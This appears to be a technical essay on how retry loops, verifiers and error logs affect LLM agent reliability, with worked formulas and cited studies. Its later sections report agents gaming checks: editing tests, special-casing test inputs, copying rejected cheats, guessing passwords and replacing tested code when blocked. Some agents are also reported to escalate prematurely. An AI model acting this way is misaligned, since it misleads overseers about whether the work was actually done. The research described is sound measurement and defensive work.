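The perfect check and the imperfect one in the last row let the same share of plans finish, so you can't distinguish them by completion rate alone. But with the imperfect check, about 55% of all runs finish with every step approved and at least one step wrong. Another 30% finish with every step correct, and even unlimited retries would raise that share only to 36%. Removing the false rejections instead would raise it to 35%, and removing the false acceptances would raise it to 76%.

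False rejections matter more when the agent has few attempts. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When the agent had only one attempt per bug, using a model to judge the proposed fixes lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected good fixes.

The other extreme is a step that cannot succeed. Here p = 0, so every accepted result is wrong, and each retry gives the check another chance to accept one. With a = 0.2 and three attempts, the check accepts a wrong result 49% of the time. Models do attempt impossible tasks. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with unreachable goals, it labelled 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54, all of which VAL would have rejected.

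### Why a late pass deserves less trust

The accuracy of accepted results stays constant only if all steps are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the steps are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.2, while t and a stay at 0.95 and 0.2. An easy step passes on the first attempt 91% of the time and a hard one only 35% of the time. By the third attempt, 98% of the steps still open are hard ones. The accuracy of a pass falls accordingly:

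| Attempt that passes | Share of all steps | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 87% |
| Second | 15% | 66% |
| Third | 8% | 56% |

A pass on a late attempt deserves less trust than a pass on the first, even though the check is the same. The earlier rejections suggest that the step is hard, and on hard steps a larger share of the results that pass are wrong. Raising K from 1 to 3 therefore lowers accuracy across all accepted results from 87% to 80%. A harness already counts attempts, so it could send late passes to a stricter check or to a person.

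Real tasks do vary this much in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Resampling against incomplete unit tests

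Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured both effects on short programming problems. HumanEval and MBPP give each problem a few unit tests, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct. They excluded problems where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the check never rejected a correct program (it was complete) but could accept an incorrect one (it was not sound).

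In one problem, the function must return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Such gaps were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

Resampling can't achieve a higher success rate than the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

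Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are penalized. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and returning no program scored zero. They did not count computing time. They drew from 200 programs per problem and repeated this 1,000 times in different random orders. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

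This is because, as in the worked example, the models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so the later passes came mostly from hard problems, where more passes were false. If accepting a wrong result does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a result is worth accepting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In the worked example, a first-attempt pass is right 87% of the time and a second-attempt pass only 66%, so the best K is 1.

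The exact limit of five shouldn't be applied to other systems. The share of false passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also chose the costs rather than measuring them in real use. People wrote the unit tests, and tests written by a model might also reject correct programs.

Later work mostly supports the idea of a ceiling, but shows that it can move. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that searches guided by an imperfect check beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples, but fell behind it as the number grew. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model verify its own answers and used much more computation for the verification. Performance kept improving, and Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook o1-preview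 on reasoning tasks. This is consistent with the formula because their system compares many candidates before it chooses, while a retry loop stops at the first pass, and because extra verification can also increase t/a.

If the judge gives scores, a harness can also change t/a by changing the pass mark. A stricter mark lowers both t and a. The ROC curve plots t and a for every possible mark, and *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the curve's shape determines how accurate rejection sampling is on a given problem.

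### How often checks accept wrong results

In recent measurements, the share of wrong answers that a single check accepts varies widely. Iyengar calculated this share for the original HumanEval tests, using programs from 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes tend to be subtler, so a small set of tests is less likely to expose them.

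This result and the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false positives can both hold, because they measure different things. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then with the measured values of a, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model's higher p more than makes up for its higher a.

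So a depends on the model as well as the check. Anyone who replaces the model in an agent has to measure a again, even if the tests stay the same. With a scoring judge, adjusting the pass mark may be enough. Iyengar found that on a set of mathematics problems, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass marks so that right answers from the two Llama models passed equally often.

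Judges on the same mathematics problems were far more lenient than the unit tests. Eight language models judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Asking several judges didn't fix this, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted slightly more right answers (95.5%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%). But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

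The table compares several of these checks by showing how often a result that passes would be right if half of all results checked were right. It includes the Universal Verifier and the older WebVoyager judge, with the rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on 140 agent runs.

| Check | t | a | Chance that a passed result is right, if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judging Blocksworld plans | 0.98 | 0.84 | 54% |
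| WebVoyager judge on agent runs | 0.76 | 0.45 | 63% |
| Eight judges on mathematics answers | 0.93 | 0.51 | 65% |
| HumanEval tests on GPT-4o's programs | about 1 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Universal Verifier on agent runs | 0.68 | 0.01 | 99% |

The Universal Verifier rejects more correct results than any other check in the table, but a pass from it is by far the strongest evidence that a result is correct. This usually makes it a good choice for a retry loop, provided the harness can support the extra attempts and the many model calls each verdict requires.

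All these rates also depend on what the judge sees. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge agent runs on four benchmarks, first from the full record of each run and then from a shortened one. When the shortened record merged several operations into one or hid the work of a second agent, about 31% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable. When it condensed the earlier history, 20% did. Putting the missing details back restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

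Long-running agents routinely shorten their records because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A judge tested on complete records may therefore have quite different values of t and a at the twentieth step of a plan, when the harness shows it a summary of the first nineteen.

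## What an error log adds to the next attempt

The calculations so far mostly use the same chance of success for every attempt at a step. In a real loop, that chance depends on what changes between attempts. A harness can repeat the same call unchanged, which suits a temporary technical fault. It can start a fresh attempt, in which the model redoes the step with no record of the earlier failure. Or it can request a repair by showing the model its failed attempt and the error log.

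### Repeating the same call

If a server times out, the agent's request may have been correct, in which case the harness only needs to send it again. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put faults like this into 102 bug-fixing tasks for coding agents. In one condition, a command to Git, a program that tracks changes to code, failed once and then worked. In another, the sandbox where the agent runs its commands failed twice and then recovered. A limit of three attempts (K = 3) is enough for both.

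Some agents still gave up too soon. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, agents in ten runs used it during a temporary sandbox failure, before changing any code. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

Agents made the opposite mistake, continuing after a permanent fault, much more often. Six other faults were permanent, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Without the handover tool, agents had seen enough evidence of the problem after about 7.5 steps on average, but then made another 39 tool calls. About a third of these runs reached the 80-step limit. A harness could reduce both mistakes by sorting technical faults itself. It could repeat a timed-out call a few times, if repeating it is safe, and go straight to the fallback when the system refuses permission.

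### One mistake, three logs

When the agent's own work is wrong, an identical repeat is much less useful. Suppose sales were 450 in March last year, 500 in February this year and 540 in March this year. The report should compare March with March, which gives growth of 20%, but the agent divides by February's figure and gets 8%. A gate recalculates the rate from the source workbook and rejects the result. The harness could then send any of these logs:

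| Type of log | What the next attempt reads |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | The result failed the check. |
| Trace | Assertion failed in check_growth, line 12, cell D14. |
| Violated rule with the offending value | Growth must compare a month with the same month last year. Cell D14 contains 8%, calculated from February (500). |

If the model is told only that its step was rejected, it has to search the whole step for the mistake. The trace narrows the search to one cell, and the last log also includes what to change. None of this feedback would help if an earlier step had imported the wrong figures, because a retry here repeats only the current step.

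The last log contains both a diagnosis (the rate uses February) and guidance (use the same month last year). Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, tested these parts separately. In their system, a model answers questions by combining facts from several passages, and a separate verifier model checks each reasoning step. If a step fails, the model can retry it up to three times. The table gives the percentage of 3,000 questions that each model answered correctly:

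| Model | No verifier | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 86.3 |

Guidance helped more than diagnosis for all three models, and adding a diagnosis to the guidance made little difference. But the researchers had trained the verifier on correct chains of reasoning, so its guidance may sometimes have supplied part of the reasoning the model was supposed to do.

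Guidance can also come from ordinary code. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studies robots that a model controls by writing programs. It pairs each type of failure with a fixed instruction. If the robot grasped an object but didn't lift it, the instruction for the next attempt is to call the lift function after the grasp. Someone has to write these instructions in advance, so this method works best for failures that recur.

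### Repair compared with another fresh attempt

A successful repair doesn't prove that the log helped, because a fresh attempt might have succeeded too. A fair comparison gives repairs that use the log and fresh attempts the same budget.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used early models to compare self-repair with drawing the same total number of programs independently. For self-repair, a model wrote a program and the harness ran the tests. If the program failed, the model read the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair.

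Olausson and colleagues found that the results depended on how they divided the budget between new programs and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did 5% better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once than when it wrote 20 independent programs. When it wrote only two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse than when it wrote 22 independent programs. They concluded that varied starting programs mattered more than additional repairs, because a varied set was more likely to include one close to a correct solution.

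Weak explanations of the faults limited the repairs. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Weaker models also did better with explanations from a stronger model.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repeated the comparison with newer models on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. Each model had either one attempt and up to four repairs, or five independent attempts:

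| Model | Solved with repairs | Solved with independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The smallest model did better with independent attempts, and two of the larger ones did better with repairs, but the largest difference was only about six problems. Arimbur also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for repairs and 0.8 for independent attempts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error messages.

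Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than independent attempts, which drew five programs for every problem. This comparison favours repair, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed. In a retry loop, independent attempts would also stop as soon as one passed.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing the failed program. It compares real feedback with a placebo, which shows the model its failed program but no useful information about the failure, and with fresh attempts, in which the model sees neither the program nor any feedback. Real feedback had no statistically significant advantage over the placebo for models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the placebo lowered the pass rate by six to seven percentage points compared with fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters,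 fresh attempts and the best repair method performed about equally well.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well models revised flawed responses with and without outside feedback. On naturally occurring examples, feedback raised the share of issues a large model resolved from 70% to 89%, and a small model's from 26% to 53%. The smaller model gained more, whereas in the programming studies small models gained little or nothing from repair. This may be because a person's comment can explain what they want, while a failed test often shows only that the output is wrong.

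### When the same choice keeps failing

Choosing a tool is simpler than writing a program, and it shows how much failures depend on luck. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose from a shortlist of ten tools after a generator had added misleading ones to the catalogue. In one test, the added tools had labels such as "official" but did nothing useful. In the other, they were near-duplicates that could push the right tool off the shortlist.

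The table gives upper bounds on the success rate. For example, 0.50 means that the true rate is at most 50%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials, the measured rates would be about 2.5 percentage points below these bounds.

| Test | No retry | One plain retry | One retry, earlier choice removed | Two retries with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading labels | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
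| Near-duplicates | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

If the failures had been purely random, a second try would have raised a 50% success rate to 75%. The bound rose only to 57%, which suggests that a plain retry corrected only about one failure in seven. Removing the rejected tool corrected about one in four. The harness can remove the tool itself, so this works even if the model can't interpret an error log.

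The last column doesn't show how much the observations helped, because those runs also had an extra retry. Yeon and colleagues also simulated the observations, including permission errors and irrelevant output, instead of running the tools.

### How quickly repairs stop working

Repairs raised the HumanEval scores of all seven models in Arimbur's study by between 4.9 and 17.1 percentage points, and the first two repairs produced 76–95% of each model's gain. Models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong output. An undefined-name error identifies the missing name, while a model given a wrong output still has to find the cause.

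Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, described the decline with an exponential curve,

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so each repair was about a third as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, and each repair kept about 63% of the previous one's effectiveness. Most of the 18 models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

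Part of this decline may come from later attempts falling mostly on hard problems, as they do in any retry loop. But the model may also get stuck on a failed approach. To find out whether starting again helped, Adnan and Kuhn cleared the history partway through and gave the model only the original problem. The total number of attempts stayed at six:

| Model | Continuous repair | Restart after 50% decline | Restart after 80% decline |
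|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

All nine models tested did better with the later restart, and seven did better with the earlier one. If the decline had come only from harder problems, clearing the history would not have helped. But some gains amount to only one or two problems, and the restart times came from the same benchmark that the researchers used to test them.

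For Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier restart point was after one debugging attempt. With K = 3, a harness could therefore make one attempt, allow one repair, and use the last attempt to start over. These experiments used short programs, so a developer would need to test that sequence on the steps of a real plan.

### Feedback that the model doesn't use

An agent can sometimes notice mistakes without a separate check, because its tools return results and error messages. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measures how often this happens, then introduces a method for training agents to recover. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of long tasks with tools and used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

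About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent recovered from 18.7% of the wrong steps, but it corrected every error in only 14.2% of those runs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it did so in only 3.4% of the runs with errors. Larger models may recover more often, but for a model of this size, returning tool results is a poor substitute for a check that rejects the wrong step.

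*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the other extreme, giving models better feedback than almost any real harness could. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model solving the problem, which could see all its earlier attempts and the explanations. The process continued for up to ten rounds.

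Good explanations of errors helped considerably. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy with explanations, compared with about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. But improvement slowed after two to four rounds. Even the best models finished 15–25 percentage points below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues calculated for models that used all the feedback correctly.

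The researchers had o4-mini classify the errors that remained for Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, to the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. These models are now old, but Kwon and colleagues found in 2026 that models still sometimes ignored correct guidance from the verifier.

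On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they could have ruled out each option once it was rejected. Jiang and colleagues got better results by drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed, but this did not close the gap. Their method resembles removing a rejected tool from an agent's list.

The researchers could not explain why models repeat some errors despite feedback. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which errors would persist. Different models got stuck on different questions, though, so another model might succeed at a step where the first no longer improves with an error log.

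### How a log can make the next attempt worse

A log usually keeps the failed attempt in the context, where the model may copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small agents often repeat the exact call that has just failed. Keeping the call in the context makes the model more likely to repeat it. Deleting the failed step restores the context that produced the mistake, so a model with no randomness in its output will make the same mistake again. The paper concludes that the context has to change, but not by adding the failed call. A log that states the violated rule without reprinting the whole attempt would meet this condition.

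*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves that clearing the context before a retry reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. In its model, a visible failure raises the error rate, so the proof doesn't cover cases where the log contains useful information. Clearing the context can also remove evidence that the agent should stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), when the failed exchange was removed from the conversation, Llama-3.1 failed to stop after errors it could not recover from.

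When an agent writes its own error log, it can carry its original misunderstanding into the next attempt. In an experiment in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), an agent that failed a puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote accounts of what had gone wrong and what to try next. In all 24 accounts, the agent blamed the way it had carried out the plan or what it had been able to observe. In 15 of them, it said to continue or retest the failed plan, and it never proposed a different one.

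Long logs take more processing and can make the useful part hard to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including enough detail to identify the failed path without overloading the next attempt with unrelated output. It also warns that a model that selects the feedback may leave out evidence against its own diagnosis. An ordinary program can avoid that problem by using the same format every time. For example, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tests a digest that lists the final status, the failing tests, up to 30 error lines and the files that the failed attempt changed.

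A clear, short log can still be wrong. The *VReAct* pilot produced an objection that no plan could meet, and RubricRefine took false criteria from wrong documentation. If several different attempts receive the same objection, the check itself may be wrong, and the harness should have a person or another check examine it.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A detailed log can also show the model how to satisfy the check without fixing the mistake. If the log for the growth rate included the expected answer, the agent could type 20% into the cell instead of fixing the formula. The result would pass the gate, but the cell would be wrong as soon as the figures changed. In the earlier formulas, a, the chance that a wrong result passes, is constant across attempts, but this kind of feedback can raise it.

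*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass is a false acceptance. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed.

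Among tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still passed 54% of those with contradictory tests and 76% of those where one test expected the wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, counted how often the test had called a function, or created a value that compared as equal to any string.

Allowing multiple submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on the original tasks, but it also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. If one task in ten had contradictory tests, this would mean about 2.7 more passes on the original tasks and 0.5 more cheats per 100 tasks. Repeated submissions could therefore still be worthwhile, although some passes on the original tasks were also cheats.

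Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only lowered performance on those tasks less and prevented agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code to fit them. Giving agents a way to flag the task for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

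Some blocked agents in the experiments by Chen and colleagues behaved similarly, guessing passwords or replacing the code that the tests were supposed to examine. Every unsafe request the researchers detected under a permanent fault came after the agent had seen enough evidence to tell that it needed outside help.

### What happens after the check catches a cheat

Rejecting a cheat keeps it out of the final result, but the agent making the next attempt may still learn from the log how the cheat works. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using teams of agents that shared a record of earlier submissions. Each programming problem had a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

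In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The record nearly always labeled that cheat as rejected by the reviewer. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Since every honest solution failed the faulty test, even a rejected cheat gave agents an example of code that could pass.

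These agents were mostly copying teammates. An agent in a retry loop sees its own earlier attempts instead, but that may not make it much less likely to copy a cheat. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier work, agents copied it in 72 of 84 cases, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. The comparison didn't test whether agents would copy a cheat less often if a check had rejected it.

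In one experiment, none of the agents given an empty record cheated, but 14% did after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed. A loop that keeps rejecting correct work because of a faulty check could create similar pressure to cheat.

How agents respond depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, and never cheated. For other models, the wording of the feedback mattered. A teammate's message that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

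Starting a new context also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record was empty. After catching a cheat, a harness may therefore do better to clear the failed code from the context and start a new attempt with a short warning that names the rule.

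## How failures build up over a long plan

Error logs and fresh attempts affect one step at a time. Whether a long plan succeeds also depends on how its mistakes relate to one another, which the formula pⁿ leaves out. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the formula assumes that every step has the same chance p of being right, regardless of what happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single mistake ruins the plan.

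Under these assumptions, an agent can complete a plan of about ln s / ln p steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, the plan can have about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete a plan about ten times as long with the same probability. An experiment in the next section has a million steps, and a 50% chance of completing that many requires an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

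### From a constant error rate to a hazard

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, doesn't need the error rate to be constant. Let the hazard hᵢ be the chance that a plan fails at step i if it has not failed before. The chance of getting through n steps is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier steps. If every hazard equals 1 − p, the product is pⁿ.

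A mistake can raise the hazard without ending the plan. For example, an agent might write a misleading note in its to-do list and carry on. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of ending the plan, and each step the plan survives has a 5% chance of leaving behind a slip like this. After a slip, the hazard rises to 10% for every later step. The table compares this with a constant hazard of 1%. The last column shows the prediction from measuring success on five-step plans and assuming a constant hazard.

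| Steps | Success with a constant 1% hazard | Success if slips raise the hazard | Prediction from five-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 83% |
| 20 | 82% | 50% | 70% |
| 40 | 67% | 17% | 48% |

The curve with slips starts close to the one without, then falls faster as more of the surviving runs carry a slip. Extrapolating from short plans therefore overestimates how well long ones will do. If an agent corrects its note, the hazard drops back to 1%, which slows the fall.

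It is not clear from agents' real success rates whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a person. He found that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. If the hazard were constant, each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

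People's success rate fell more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would have them completing about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), later analyses found that agents' hazard also seemed to fall as tasks got longer, and Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard in 2026. Zhao argues that the success curves cannot support a falling hazard either, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half the tasks and 90% of the time on the rest. Its average for a single step is 94.5%, which would predict 32% success at 20 steps. Its actual success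 rate is 47%, because most of the runs that last that long are on easy tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the curves are also compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard, an agent's chance of failing at each moment if it hasn't failed yet, changes during a task. Two successes on the same task are as likely as one success on a task twice as long if the hazard is constant, and more likely if it rises as the agent progresses. In one release of METR's data, results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Zhao adds that the same pattern could also appear if human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty.

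### Errors that lead to more errors

An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by changing the agent's earlier mistakes directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total did not lose a second point.

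Most models almost always got the first addition right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any loss of accuracy had to come from the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but they too did worse when some were wrong.

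Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in their input, or that leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the conversation may help.

Reasoning may not be enough on harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful verification removed the effect. The difference may be that a failed solution gives the model an entire line of argument to copy, whereas a wrong total contains no reasoning.

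Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They caution that deciding which steps in these tasks are wrong is a matter of judgement.

In the addition task, keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

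In office work, the mistake may also be in a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the agent's record of an action from its lasting consequences, and finds that cleaning the record does harm when the consequences remain. If an agent has put a wrong growth rate into a workbook, deleting that step from the conversation leaves the wrong figure in place and removes a clue that it is there. A harness that clears a rejected attempt from the context should therefore also restore the files, as recovery blocks did.

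In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks. They conclude that independent compounding is a useful null model (a baseline to compare data with) but not an empirically confirmed law. They think the evidence points towards runs either going well or derailing badly. In the Vending-Bench simulation, for example, agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop and rarely escapes. These collapses show no clear link with the context filling up, and the survey found no general theory that predicts them.

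### How often agents recover

Agents sometimes recover from their errors, so the assumption that they never do is also wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,403 errors from runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Without outside help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78.

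The recovery rate depends on the model. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Li and Cai measured a much lower rate, 18.7%, for the small Qwen3-8B, although they used different tasks and counted differently.

An agent that recovers from one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 21% of those on which they recovered from none, and 18% of those on which they recovered from only some. Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none, as one would expect if every part of the task has to be right. But agents may both recover from more errors and complete more tasks when the tasks are easy, so these figures don't measure how much a recovery helps.

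Quick recoveries also affect how often to check an agent's work. A check after every mouse click would reject some mistaken clicks that the agent was about to correct. A check at the end of a step, such as updating the slides, gives the agent time to notice that it has opened the wrong file.

### The first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs to find out where long runs go wrong. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 of them, fixed software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Language models then sorted the mistakes into types. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

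After a first mistake, the agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. These figures count a recovery only if the agent solves the whole task, so they are not directly comparable with the rates Duan and colleagues report for single errors.

The first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning (46% of the runs that went wrong). Invalid commands and repeated actions were also common, but most resulted from an earlier mistake. A gate that rejects malformed commands may therefore keep catching them while the false belief that causes them stays in the agent's plan.

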